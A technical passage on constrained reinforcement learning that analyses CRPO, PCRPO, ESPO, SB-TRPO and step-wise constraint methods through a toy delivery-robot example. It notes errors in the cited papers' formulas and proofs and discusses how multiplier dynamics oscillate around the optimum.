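The designer sets two slack values, h⁻ ≤ 0 and h⁺ ≥ 0. In each round the agent estimates V_c and chooses one of three modes:

- above b + h⁺, it takes a step on cost alone;
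- below b + h⁻, it takes a step on reward alone;
- in between, it blends the two with weights x_r and x_c, which are non-negative and add up to one.

If both slack values are zero, the band shrinks to a point and the method is CRPO without a tolerance.

The simplest blend scores actions by x_rQ_r − x_cQ_c. Dividing this score by x_r changes only the step size, so a blended step has the same direction as a Lagrangian step with λ = x_c/x_r. Equal weights are therefore equivalent to λ = 1, even if the task requires a different trade-off between reward and cost.

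For the robot, the right rate is 0.6. Suppose its band runs from 0.35 to 0.45, with α = 0.2 and equal weights. Two cost steps from 50/50 lower its cost to 0.401, inside the band. Each blended step then changes its log-odds of going fast by 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 1) = −0.04. The blend does not depend on where the limit lies, so the cost keeps falling until it leaves the band at 0.345. One reward step raises it to 0.373, three blended steps lower it to 0.345 again, and the cycle repeats.

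This swing is less than half as wide as CRPO's, which ran from 0.373 to 0.440. The robot gives up some reward for this steadier behaviour. Over a cycle it averages a cost of 0.359 and a reward of 0.615, compared with 0.392 and 0.635 for the policies CRPO stored. The hidden multiplier from CRPO's switching also reappears as the ratio of the total weight on cost to the total weight on reward. In one cycle these totals are 1.5 and 2.5, which gives a ratio of 0.6.

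A larger weight on reward moves the robot to the other edge of the band. With x_r = 0.7, the blend acts like λ ≈ 0.43, and the cost climbs until a cost step lowers it. Once the robot settles into this pattern, its cost stays between 0.401 and 0.454, above the limit in every round. Only x_r = 0.625 stops the drift, and the robot then stays wherever it entered the band.

The effect of equal weights also depends on the unit of cost. If going fast has a cost of 0.5 and the limit is 0.2, the task is the same, but λ* is 1.2 and equal weights now raise the cost instead of lowering it.

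PCRPO's ablation tests are consistent with this. Gu and colleagues found that the cost settled at the band's boundary when the band's width was constant, and at the cost limit when the band shrank during training. As the band shrinks, the blend has less room to drift, and by the end of training the agent switches almost as CRPO does.

### Gradient conflict and projection

PCRPO and ESPO use the plain blend only when reward and cost do not conflict. Let g_r be the gradient of V_r with respect to the policy's parameters, the direction in which reward rises fastest. Let g_c be the gradient of −V_c, the direction in which cost falls fastest. The two conflict if the angle θ between them exceeds 90°. A small step along either gradient then makes the other objective worse, and a step along the plain blend can also make one of the objectives worse.

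Projection removes the harmful part of each gradient before adding them. For the reward gradient, we look for a number k such that g_r − k g_c is at right angles to g_c. This requires g_r·g_c − k‖g_c‖² = 0, so k = g_r·g_c/‖g_c‖². Doing the same for the cost gradient gives the combined direction

g = x_r [ g_r − (g_r·g_c/‖g_c‖²) g_c ] + x_c [ g_c − (g_r·g_c/‖g_r‖²) g_r ].

Since g_r·g_c = ‖g_r‖‖g_c‖ cosθ, collecting the terms gives g = y_r g_r + y_c g_c with

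- y_r = x_r − x_c cosθ ‖g_c‖/‖g_r‖, and
- y_c = x_c − x_r cosθ ‖g_r‖/‖g_c‖.

When the gradients conflict, cosθ is negative, so both weights are at least as large as the original ones. For a small gradient step of size η, reward rises by about ηx_r‖g_r‖² sin²θ and cost falls by about ηx_c‖g_c‖² sin²θ, so neither objective gets worse.

The final version of the ESPO paper gives different weights. Its formula for y_r is x_r(1 + cosθ ‖g_c‖/‖g_r‖), and its proof assumes cosθ is non-negative under conflict, when it is negative. The conclusion that y_r ≥ x_r still holds with the correct formula, but the error affects another result below. The paper's description of the algorithm also swaps the two rules, assigning projection to the case without conflict.

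The robot with two speeds can change only how often it goes fast, so its reward and cost gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Projection removes the harmful part of each gradient, which here is the whole gradient, so the policy stops changing as soon as the robot enters the band. Equal x_r and x_c give weights y_r = 1.33 and y_c = 0.80. The ratio y_c/y_r is 0.6, which equals λ*, the exchange rate at which the softmax update leaves the policy unchanged.

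The same can happen in larger problems. At any cost level in the band, the two gradients are usually exactly opposed when a policy earns the most reward possible at that cost. The projected update can therefore stop at a policy that is optimal for a limit of 0.36 or 0.44 when the designer set the limit at 0.40.

### ESPO's four softmax updates

For policies with a separate parameter for each state and action, the ESPO paper turns these rules into natural policy gradient steps. There are four of them, one for each single objective and two for the band. In the notation used here, with α = η/(1−γ), they are:

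- reward only: π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s) exp(αQ_r(s,a)) / Z_r(s);
- cost only: π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s) exp(−αQ_c(s,a)) / Z_c(s);
- blend without conflict: π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s) exp(α[x_rQ_r(s,a) − x_cQ_c(s,a)]) / Z_x(s);
- blend with conflict: π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s) exp(α[y_rQ_r(s,a) − y_cQ_c(s,a)]) / Z_y(s).

Each update needs its own normalising sum because the exponents differ:

- Z_r(s) = Σ_a π_t(a|s) exp(αQ_r(s,a));
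- Z_c(s) = Σ_a π_t(a|s) exp(−αQ_c(s,a));
- Z_x(s) = Σ_a π_t(a|s) exp(α[x_rQ_r(s,a) − x_cQ_c(s,a)]);
- Z_y(s) = Σ_a π_t(a|s) exp(α[y_rQ_r(s,a) − y_cQ_c(s,a)]).

The weights are the same in every state, since they come from the gradients of the policy's overall reward and cost.

The lemma in the ESPO paper has +Q_c in its exponents and normalising sums, although Q_c is a cost and the paper defines g_c as the direction that lowers it. An agent that followed the printed formula would make costly actions more likely whenever it broke the limit. The main text also swaps the labels for reward-only and cost-only rounds. With −Q_c throughout, the four updates match the three modes.

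To see how they differ, suppose the robot can also park, with no reward and no cost. It currently goes fast with probability 0.4, goes slow with probability 0.3 and parks with probability 0.3. This policy's reward is 0.52 and its cost is 0.40. The table shows one step from it with α = 1 and equal weights x_r and x_c.

| Update | Weights on Q_r and −Q_c | Z | New reward | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
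| Reward only | 1 and 0 | 1.835 | 0.690 | 0.593 |
| Cost only | 0 and 1 | 0.747 | 0.358 | 0.197 |
| Plain blend | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.066 | 0.513 | 0.375 |
| Projected blend | 1.05 and 0.90 | 1.223 | 0.531 | 0.381 |

The angle between the gradients is about 160°, so ESPO would use the projected blend. This raises the reward and lowers the cost, mostly by replacing parking with slow driving. The plain blend lowers the cost a little more but reduces the reward.

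### Why the projected update can still raise the cost

Projection protects both objectives when the agent takes an ordinary gradient step. ESPO's softmax updates are natural gradient steps, which multiply the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F. This changes the step's direction, so the protection is no longer guaranteed.

Suppose the robot parks 5% of the time, goes slow 55% and goes fast 40%, so its cost is again 0.40. With equal x_r and x_c, the projected weights are y_r = 1.32 and y_c = 0.80. Going fast then scores 0.524, going slow 0.529 and parking 0. Fast and slow are nearly tied, so both gain probability from parking. With α = 1, the cost rises from 0.400 to 0.407.

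An ordinary gradient step with the same weights would lower the cost slightly. The two updates differ because a rare action such as parking has little effect on the ordinary gradients and the angle between them, but counts fully in the softmax update.

No other choice of x_r and x_c would help, because a small softmax step lowers the cost of this policy only if y_c/y_r is above 0.633, and the projection formula always gives a ratio between 0.599 and 0.607. The designer could fix this by measuring lengths and angles with the inverse of F instead of the ordinary dot product. In this example, equal weights would then give a ratio of 0.66, and the cost would fall.

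### What ESPO's theorem covers

For tabular softmax policies and estimated Q-values, Gu and colleagues state the same bound as for CRPO, up to constants. The expected reward gap and excess cost both shrink as 1/√T, so the band does not improve the convergence rate in theory. Gu and colleagues say the theorem also covers PCRPO, which has the same three modes and had no such rate before.

The theorem applies to a policy drawn at random from the run. In this draw, policies from reward-only rounds have weight 1, those from blended rounds have weight x_r or y_r, and those from cost-only rounds have weight 0. In practice the algorithm returns the last policy, which the theorem does not cover.

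The proof follows CRPO's and measures progress by the distance D_t to the best policy within the limit, π*. For exact Q-values, the bound on log Z from the reward-only proof gives a simple version of the main step. If a round puts weight w_r on reward and w_c on cost, then

D_t − D_{t+1} ≥ α(1−γ) [ w_r g_t + w_c (V_c(π_t) − V_c(π*)) ] − α²(w_r + w_c)² / (2(1−γ)²),

where g_t is again the reward gap. Adding up the rounds bounds the weighted total of the reward gaps, just as for CRPO, provided that three conditions hold.

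The proof requires that the cost term not be negative. It ensures this by setting h⁻ = 0, so that a policy in the band never has a lower cost than π*. The proof therefore covers only a band that starts at the limit and extends upwards. If the lower edge is below the limit, the bound on the average reward gap can grow by up to |h⁻| times the ratio of cost weight to reward weight. For the robot, with h⁻ = −0.05 and equal weights, the bound can grow by up to 0.05, and the actual loss over a cycle was 0.025.

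Blended rounds must also give reward enough weight. The proof assumes x_r ≥ 1/2, so if at least half of the T rounds include reward, the total weight on reward is at least T/4. Without a minimum weight, the bound on the average gap could become arbitrarily large.

Finally, w_r + w_c must stay small, because its square multiplies the last term. The printed proof uses only the first power, which makes little difference as long as the sum is bounded. The proof assumes that y_r + y_c ≤ 2, which is false in general. The sum is 2.13 for the robot with two speeds, and it grows without limit as the gradients become more unequal. If the reward gradient is 20 times as long as the cost gradient and the angle between them is 120°, equal weights give y_r = 0.51 and y_c = 5.5. The last term is then 36 times as large as for a plain blend.

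The designer can create such inequality just by changing the unit of cost. Dividing both weights by their sum would keep the step's direction and limit its size, but in this example it would leave reward a weight of only 0.09, too little for the argument about T/4. Actual updates may be less extreme than the bound, since the reward and cost terms in the exponent can partly cancel, but the theorem still needs either an assumption on the gradient ratio or a different proof.

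Even if these gaps close, the guarantee will be weak at realistic run lengths. In the example with 100 states and ten actions, where CRPO's tolerance was about 18,600/√T, the proof's formula for h⁺ gives about 24,600/√T. With that h⁺, the agent would never take a cost-only step in a run of fewer than about six million rounds.

### Does the agent stay in the band?

According to a separate result on oscillation in the ESPO paper, once the cost is below b + h⁺, the agent can choose its weights so that it never needs another cost-only round. CRPO may keep returning to such rounds, so ESPO would spend at least as many rounds on reward as CRPO.

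The proof has two cases. If the agent has just taken a reward step from below the band, a small enough step size prevents it from jumping over the band in one round. The argument for this case is sound as long as the band is wide enough for the step. If the agent is already in the band, the proof sets x_c = 1 and concludes that the cost cannot rise.

Setting x_c = 1 makes x_r zero, but the convergence theorem requires x_r to be at least 1/2, so the two results cannot both apply to the same round. Without conflict, a blend with x_c = 1 is also identical to a cost step, although the result counts it as a round that optimises reward.

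When the reward and cost gradients conflict, the correct projection formula gives y_r = −cosθ ‖g_c‖/‖g_r‖ for x_c = 1, which is positive. The proof's inequality then guarantees only that a weighted sum of reward and cost improves, so the cost alone may still rise. The formula as printed would make y_r zero and hide this problem. The robot that parks 5% of the time is a counterexample. If its cost of 0.40 were the upper edge of the band, every permitted blend would push its cost above the band.

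Blending may still reduce oscillation in practice. Near the balance point, a blended step moves the policy less than full steps in alternating directions do, as the robot's narrower swing shows. But the reduction depends on the weights and the step size, and the proof does not establish it for the projected update.

### What PCRPO's improvement result measures

PCRPO has its own theorems on monotonic improvement, which guarantee that each step leaves an objective no worse than before. Gu and colleagues take g_r + g_c as the gradient of that objective, so the objective is V_r − V_c, with reward and cost weighted equally. The theorems don't involve the limit or λ*.

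For the robot with two speeds, V_r − V_c = 0.4 − 0.4p, where p is the probability of going fast. This difference is largest when the robot always goes slow (p = 0), which earns a reward of 0.40. The best policy within the limit is p = 0.4, which earns 0.64. Every step from p = 0.4 towards p = 0 therefore improves the theorem's objective but takes the robot further from the constrained optimum. Reward-only steps below the band eventually correct this, but the theorem does not cover them because they lower V_r − V_c.

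*Safe and Balanced*, a later paper by Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), keeps the cost out of the blend. Its method, CR-MOPO, is for agents with several rewards. As long as every constraint holds, CR-MOPO compromises between conflicting rewards by looking for an update that maximizes the smallest weighted gain among them, while limiting the KL change and staying close to the weighted average gradient. If a constraint is violated, the agent sets the rewards aside and takes a step on that constraint's cost alone, as in CRPO.

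### How sample size follows gradient conflict

ESPO's second idea is to spend data where the update is hardest to get right. Starting from a default sample size X, the agent collects

- X(1 + ζ⁺) samples after a blended round with conflict, and
- X(1 + ζ⁻) samples otherwise,

where ζ⁺ ≥ 0 and −1 < ζ⁻ ≤ 0. Rounds on reward alone or cost alone count as having no conflict, because only one gradient is in use.

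Projection gives both Q-values larger weights, so an error in either one changes the policy more. Moving samples from rounds without conflict to rounds with conflict should therefore reduce the total weighted error. Gu and colleagues use this argument to prove that ESPO needs fewer samples than the same algorithm with a fixed sample size. They assume that the estimation error falls linearly as the sample grows, which can be accurate only over a small range. The error of an average typically shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, so halving the sample raises the error by about 41%.

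The proof also leaves out reward-only rounds, where the experiments use smaller samples too. It therefore supports shifting data between blended rounds, but provides little evidence about the savings from using less data in all other rounds.

### How ESPO did in tests

The experiments used five simulated robot tasks. Three come from Safety-MuJoCo, where the cost reflects both speed and the robot's general condition, and the baselines were CRPO and PCRPO. The other two come from Omnisafe, where the cost depends on speed, and the baselines were PPO-Lagrangian, CUP and PCPO, which projects each reward step back towards the limit.

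| Task | Limit | Band | Samples for ESPO | Samples for each baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 40 | all costs up to 40 | 5.7 million | 8 million |
| Walker | 40 | all costs from 40 up | 6.2 million | 8 million |
| Humanoid Standup | 1,400 | 1,400 to 1,700 | 5.1 million | 8 million |
| Hopper | 25 | 16 to 34 | 7.3 million | 10 million |
| Ant | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 7.6 million | 10 million |

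The average saving is 29% on Safety-MuJoCo and about 25% on Omnisafe. Training was also faster. It took 50 minutes on Reacher, compared with 57 for CRPO and 67 for PCRPO, and 155 minutes on Hopper, compared with 215 to 315 for the baselines there. ESPO earned more reward than CRPO and PCRPO on Reacher and Walker, and about as much as PCRPO on Humanoid Standup. CRPO and PCRPO had trouble meeting the cost limit on Reacher, as did CUP and PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper. PCPO met the limit on Hopper but earned less reward than ESPO.

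These sample counts are totals for a whole training run, not the amounts each method needed to reach a given reward. On Safety-MuJoCo, a baseline run had 500 rounds of 16,000 samples, or 8 million in total, however quickly the agent learned. ESPO saved samples by collecting fewer in many of those rounds. On Reacher, it used 30% fewer samples whenever there was no conflict, which would have totaled 5.6 million if it had used the smaller size in every round. Its actual total was 5.7 million, which suggests that conflict almost never affected the sample size there. On Walker and Humanoid Standup, ζ⁺ was zero, so the agent never collected more than the default amount.

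The bands also differ a great deal between tasks. Walker's band has no upper edge, so the agent never takes a cost-only step, while Reacher's has no lower edge, so the agent never takes a reward-only step. Each task thus uses only two of the three modes. The designer also has to choose the slack values, blend weights and sample sizes that replace the multiplier's settings. The experiments used at least three random seeds, which is few for comparing methods with this many task-specific choices.

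Gu and colleagues also counted how often each method used each mode on Humanoid Standup. ESPO spent 298 of 500 rounds on reward alone, 199 on a blend and 3 on cost alone, so 99.4% of its rounds were at least partly on reward. For CRPO the figure was 35.6%, with 178 rounds on reward and 322 on cost. This is good evidence that the band reduces the number of cost-only rounds. The difference is smaller if each blended round counts as half a reward round, which lowers ESPO's share to about 80%. ESPO also updates on cost alone in this task only when the cost is more than 300 above the limit, a margin wide enough to make such rounds rare by design.

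## What happens to the weight when a constraint is hard?

The methods described so far all allow small violations. CRPO allows them up to its tolerance, the soft band extends above the limit, and NPG-PD's guarantee allows an excess that shrinks with training. Some designers need a stricter constraint, which they call "hard". Papers use that word for at least three requirements, and each changes the exponent of the softmax update differently.

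| Meaning of "hard" | Requirement | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact limit | The returned policy has V_c ≤ b, with no tolerance | Still α(Q_r − λQ_c), with λ adjusted to a limit below b |
| Zero cost | V_c = 0 | The same, but no known upper bound on λ |
| Limit at every step | No single step costs more than a set amount | αQ_r for safe actions, minus infinity for the rest |

With an exact limit of 0.4, the delivery robot can still go fast 40% of the time and earn 0.64. If its cost must be zero, it has to go slow all the time and earns 0.40. A limit of 0.4 on the cost of each step also rules out going fast, because each fast step has a cost of 1.

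*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) describes another usage, in which some papers call a violation "hard" if low-cost training episodes cannot offset it. This usage concerns the learning period, not the final policy.

### Training against a lower limit

As with NPG-PD, the designer can remove a small excess by training the agent on a lower limit, b − Δ, where Δ is at least as large as the excess. The exponent changes only through λ, which now rises whenever the cost exceeds b − Δ.

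We can work out what the margin costs by mixing two policies. Let π* be the best policy for the original limit and π̄ a safe policy with slack ξ, so that its cost is at most b − ξ. Before each run, the agent follows π̄ with probability Δ/ξ and π* otherwise. The expected cost is then at most b − Δ, and the reward falls by

(Δ/ξ) × [V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄)] ≤ Δ/((1−γ)ξ).

For the robot with Δ = 0.05 and ξ = 0.4, this means following "always slow" in one run out of eight. A margin wider than the largest available slack would leave no feasible policy.

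Bai and colleagues add this margin to NPG-PD and call the result C-NPG-PDA, where the C stands for conservative. They prove that the average cost over the run stays within the original limit, although individual policies may exceed it. The margin has to cover every source of error, including the error that remains when the policy class cannot represent every policy. Designers who use a neural network rarely know how large that remaining error is.

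The test used one random problem with ten states and five actions, with the margin set by hand to 0.5, a tenth of the range of possible constraint values. The violation disappeared, while NPG-PD without a margin still violated the constraint after 7,000 rounds. Reward converged at a similar speed in both cases.

### What strictness costs in samples

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) compares two goals that both require a reward within ε of the optimum. Relaxed feasibility lets the cost exceed the limit b by up to ε, while strict feasibility requires it to stay at or below b.

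Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, work out how many episodes each goal takes when the agent has to learn by acting in the environment. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers are

- SAH³/ε² for relaxed feasibility, and
- SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) for strict feasibility, where ξ is now the largest slack of any policy.

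The extra factor of H²/ξ² comes from the margin. Without discounting, rewards add up to at most H, so a margin of Δ can reduce reward by up to ΔH/ξ. To keep this loss below ε/2, Liu and colleagues set Δ = ξε/(2H). The agent must then estimate its cost to within about ξε/H instead of ε, and substituting that accuracy for ε in the relaxed formula gives the strict one. With H = 100 steps and a slack of ξ = 5, the strict constraint takes about 400 times as many episodes as the relaxed one.

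Slack does not appear in the relaxed count because the agent trains on b + ε/2, which gives every feasible policy a slack of at least ε/2. Both counts match known lower bounds up to logarithms, so a better algorithm could not avoid the extra data that strictness requires. For each λ, Liu and colleagues' algorithm computes the best policy in a learned model of the environment, then mixes the results, so it is not a softmax method.

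Confident-NPG-CMDP does use the softmax update on combined Q-values. Tian, Yang and Szepesvári (2024), in *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs*, designed it for problems with too many states to list, where every policy's Q-values are weighted sums of d given features. The agent learns in a simulator that it can restart from any state it has already visited. The number of simulator queries is at most of order

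- d²/(ε³ξ³(1−γ)¹¹) for relaxed feasibility, and
- d²/(ε³ξ⁶(1−γ)¹⁴) for strict feasibility.

Replacing ε with εξ(1−γ) turns the first bound into the second, as in the tabular case. With γ = 0.9, the ratio between the two bounds is 8 if the slack is 5, and about 15,600 if the slack is 0.4.

The 1/ε³ data requirement depends on the policy being a softmax. A softmax policy changes gradually and gives every action a nonzero probability, so the agent can reweight old data to evaluate its newer policies and collect new data only at intervals. Collecting new data in every round would raise the total to 1/ε⁴, as in NPG-PD.

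Strict feasibility is also more sensitive to imperfect features. If the features cannot represent the Q-values exactly, relaxed feasibility degrades in proportion to the error, but the strict guarantee requires the error to be below a threshold. For ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and a slack of 0.4, that threshold is less than 0.00001, while Q-values can be as large as 10.

### Why a zero limit removes the bound on λ

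For collisions and other catastrophes, the natural limit b on expected cost is zero. If costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that, with probability one, the agent incurs no cost. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has the same result for single states, where V_c(s) is zero exactly when the policy is certain to stay safe from s onwards. Any positive limit permits some violations and so cannot express a constraint on every state, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. This is the usual objection to average costs, and it does not apply when b = 0.

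No policy can have a cost below zero, so a limit of zero leaves no slack and Slater's condition fails. The bound on the optimal multiplier λ* has the slack in its denominator, so it becomes infinite. NPG-PD uses this bound to cap the multiplier, so it no longer has a finite cap.

A finite λ may still be enough. For the robot, any λ above 0.6 makes going slow the better action. But if going fast caused a cost of 1 on only one trip in a thousand, λ would have to exceed 600. A designer who doesn't know how rare the accidents are cannot set a safe cap on λ in advance.

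The multiplier also can never fall when b = 0, because its update adds η_λ(V_c − b), which is then never negative. With the NPG-PD settings used earlier, α ≈ 1.39 and η_λ = 0.2, the robot's λ climbs to about 1.60 and stays there, well above the 0.6 required. If the policy came from a network that could not push the probability of going fast below 1%, λ would grow by at least 0.002 every round, indefinitely.

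### The softmax update as a filter

Suppose αλ has reached 10. The cost term then multiplies the odds of going fast by e^−10, or about 0.000045, in a single update. If we ignore reward, a robot that starts at 50/50 would then go fast about once in 22,000 trips.

Reward still matters among actions with equal cost. Take the robot that can also park, starting with probability one third on each action, with α = 1 and λ = 10. After one update it goes slow 60% of the time, parks 40% of the time and goes fast 0.005% of the time. As λ grows further, the update approaches

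π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s) exp(αQ_r(s,a)) / Σ_a′ π_t(a′|s) exp(αQ_r(s,a′)),

where a and a′ range only over the actions with the lowest cost Q-value in state s. All other actions get probability zero. The update has become a filter that keeps the least costly actions and ranks them by reward.

This filter compares actions with each other, not with a safety standard, so it keeps the least dangerous action even when every action is dangerous. It also works poorly for rare accidents, because a cost difference of 0.001 changes the odds by only 1% at αλ = 10. Raising λ strengthens the filter but also magnifies errors in Q_c. At λ = 100, an error of 0.01 shifts an action's score by 1, more than the difference in reward between fast and slow.

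### How an agent becomes safe but useless

A more basic problem is that Q_c depends on the agent's current policy, so an action may look dangerous only because the agent hasn't yet learned to act safely afterward.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) show in *SB-TRPO* how a hard constraint can trap constrained policy optimization (CPO). In each round, CPO looks for the highest-reward policy that meets the cost limit and has a KL divergence of at most δ from the current policy. If none exists, it takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the cost as much as the KL cap allows. For small steps, a recovery step is close to a softmax update on −Q_c alone, so the weight on cost is infinite relative to the weight on reward.

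The example has two states, which we can picture as a robot at the entrance to a busy corridor and the same robot inside it. The robot earns reward only if it enters. Inside, it can drive carefully at no cost or carelessly at some cost. The best policy is to enter and drive carefully, which earns γ. A new robot sometimes drives carelessly, so entering has a positive expected cost. The KL cap keeps every probability above zero, so the cost never reaches exactly zero and every round is a recovery step. No recovery step makes entering more likely. If the robot starts by entering half the time and γ = 0.9, its reward can never exceed 0.45, half of what is possible.

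A softmax agent with a large but finite λ can escape this trap if its Q-values are exact. At first it enters less often, but it also stops driving carelessly, so the cost of entering falls towards zero and the reward can make it enter more often again. With an infinite λ, the first update sets the probability of entering to zero, and no later update can raise it.

### Asking for only part of the cost reduction

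SB-TRPO avoids the trap by demanding less safety progress in each round. Let c_t be the lowest cost of any policy within the KL cap. The agent maximises reward under that cap, subject to

V_c(π_{t+1}) ≤ V_c(π_t) − β [V_c(π_t) − c_t],

where the safety bias β is above 0 and at most 1. With β = 1, the agent must take the whole available reduction, and the method is CPO with both of its phases. With a smaller β, the corridor robot can use part of the permitted policy change to drive more carefully without also having to stay out.

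For small steps, the exact solution is a natural gradient step on V_r − λV_c, and the agent computes a new λ in each round. This weight can fall after it has risen, unlike a Lagrange multiplier when the cost limit is zero.

For finite MDPs, Wagner and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the lowest achievable value for every β, and that if β is below 1, reward converges to the highest achievable value at that cost. The theorem gives no convergence rate and assumes that the agent solves each round's problem exactly. Their practical version computes one step for reward and one for cost, each as large as the KL cap allows, and mixes them with just enough of the cost step to achieve the required cost reduction. This mixture can gain less reward than the exact solution. If the two steps are at right angles and β = 0.75, it gets 75% of the possible cost reduction and 25% of the possible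 reward gain, whereas the exact solution would get 66% of the reward gain.

The tests used seven simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with a cost limit of zero and β = 0.75 throughout. Each method trained for 20 million steps with five random seeds. The table shows the "safe reward", which counts any run with a cost as zero, followed by the share of runs with no cost.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
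|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5, 99% | 0.96, 99% | 7.5, 86% |
| Point Push | 0.33, 79% | −1.2, 77% | −0.29, 59% |
| Car Push | 0.38, 71% | −1.3, 93% | −0.13, 65% |
| Point Goal | 1.6, 68% | −1.3, 86% | 1.3, 47% |
| Car Goal | 1.4, 66% | −0.73, 82% | 1.2, 45% |
| Hopper Velocity | 860, 100% | 880, 100% | 510, 58% |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48, 98% | −3.8, 99% | 18, 57% |

CPO's safe reward is negative on five of the seven tasks, which fits the corridor example. SB-TRPO earns a positive reward on all seven, but it incurs a cost in about a third of its runs on the two Goal tasks, where CPO is clearly safer. If every cost is a catastrophe, neither result is acceptable. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, and recommend additional safeguards once the agent is in use.

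The SB-TRPO paper compares SB-TRPO with ten methods, but not with CRPO or PCRPO, whose code is reportedly not public. It also finds that reward and safety trade off almost linearly as β varies between 0.6 and 0.9. In theory every β below 1 leads to the same final reward and cost, but in runs of realistic length β acts as another weight that the designer has to choose.

### Limits that hold at every step

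When the cost of each step has a positive limit, the cost Q-value no longer indicates whether every step stays within that limit. It sums future costs, so a low-cost step can offset a high-cost one, and it averages over possible outcomes, so a small chance of a serious violation has little effect on it.

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces the sum of costs with the worst violation along the trajectory. If three steps are each 1 below the limit and one is 0.2 above it, the sum is −2.8 and looks safe, but the maximum is 0.2 and shows the violation. A maximum does not add up across steps the way reward does, so the agent can't merge the two into the Q-value of a single reward.

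For tasks with a fixed number of steps, one can instead list the safe states and actions, working backwards from the end. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, use these rules:

- every state after the last step is safe;
- an action is safe if its own cost is within the limit and every state it might lead to is safe;
- a state is safe if it has at least one safe action.

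Entering a room can therefore be unsafe even if it costs nothing, because every action inside the room may break the limit. Any nonzero chance of reaching an unsafe state rules out an action, even a one-in-a-million chance that would barely change Q_c. The corridor robot may still enter, because a safe action is available inside, regardless of its current policy.

If these sets of safe actions are known, a softmax agent does not need λ. It applies the update with αQ_r to the safe actions, gives the others probability zero, and leaves them out of the normalising sum.

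A similar filter can enforce a cap on the total damage in each run, which Wachi and colleagues list as a separate type of constraint. Castellano and colleagues add the remaining damage budget to the state and compute the smallest budget with which each action is safe. This minimum is the largest value, over all possible next states, of the current step's damage plus the smallest budget needed from that next state. In their two-direction example, going left needs a budget of 1 and going right needs none. Any action that needs more than the remaining budget gets a barrier of minus infinity added to its reward Q-value, and the exponential turns this into a probability of zero.

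### What it takes to learn the safe sets

An agent that doesn't know the costs must learn which actions are safe. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) presents LSVI-NEW, which starts from behaviour known to be safe and extends it. The agent deliberately overestimates costs and builds its safe sets backwards from those estimates. It then takes the safe action with the highest reward Q-value, which includes bonuses for uncertainty about current, past and future steps. Without these bonuses, the overestimated costs could keep the agent from ever trying the best safe actions.

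With high probability, LSVI-NEW stays within the limit at every step of every episode. Its regret, the total reward it loses over K episodes compared with the best safe policy, is at most of order

dH³√(dK)/Δ_c,

where d is the number of features and Δ_c measures how far the known safe behaviour is below the limit. Slack is again in the denominator, and halving it doubles the bound. Shi and colleagues also prove that every safe algorithm must have a regret of at least order H/Δ_c², so some dependence on the slack is unavoidable.

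The guarantee requires substantial prior knowledge. The agent must start with a safe policy, since nothing else could protect it in the first episode, and it must know which states each action can lead to. Rewards and transitions must also vary smoothly with the features.

Two other algorithms do not need a known safe policy, but they accept some violations during learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) presents an algorithm that explores aggressively, and proves that both its regret and its total violation grow only as √K. Zuo and colleagues' algorithm keeps every action that might still be safe and removes an action once the evidence shows it is unsafe. It has the same √K growth in the worst case but can do much better on easy problems. Step limits can make learning about reward easier, because they may rule out the actions with the most unpredictable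 results. Zuo and colleagues show that regret grows only as a power of log K if no safe policy's total reward depends on chance.

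## Is the agent safe while it learns, and is its final policy safe?

The delivery robot's average cost over 100 rounds of NPG-PD was just above the limit, but the robot broke the limit in about 45 of those rounds. NPG-PD's guarantee covers only the average, and CRPO's covers a policy drawn at random from the run. But a designer usually cares about whether the final policy is safe, because that is the one people will use. If training happens in the real world, the designer also cares about how badly the agent breaks the limit during training.

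### Why the robot circles the best policy

Let z be the log-odds of going fast and p its probability. If the policy and the multiplier have the same very small step size, their updates approximate a continuous motion with

z′ = 0.6 − λ and λ′ = p − 0.4,

where the prime marks a rate of change. The robot speeds up while λ is below 0.6, and λ rises while the cost is above 0.4. Both stand still only at the optimum, where p = 0.4 and λ = 0.6. The robot never gets there from anywhere else, because the quantity

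E = (λ − 0.6)²/2 + log(1 + e^z) − 0.4z

stays constant. The derivative of log(1 + e^z) is p, so E changes at the rate

(λ − 0.6)(p − 0.4) + (p − 0.4)(0.6 − λ) = 0.

E is lowest at the optimum, and the points that share any given higher value of E form a closed loop around it. Up to a constant, E equals KL(π*‖π) + (λ − λ*)²/2, where the first term measures how far the policy is from π* and the second how far the multiplier is from λ*. Whenever one term shrinks, the other grows by the same amount.

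Suppose the robot starts with the right policy, p = 0.4, but with λ = 0. Then λ swings between 0 and 1.2 forever, and p swings between 0.15 and 0.69. Since λ returns to its starting value after every cycle, p must average exactly 0.4 over the cycle, and the reward averages 0.64. But the robot passes through p = 0.4 only twice per cycle, each time with the wrong λ.

Each update takes a finite, straight step along a curved loop and ends slightly outside it, so the updates drift outward. With both step sizes at 0.1, each lap near the optimum is about 17% wider than the one before. The laps stop widening once λ reaches zero and clipping keeps it from going negative.

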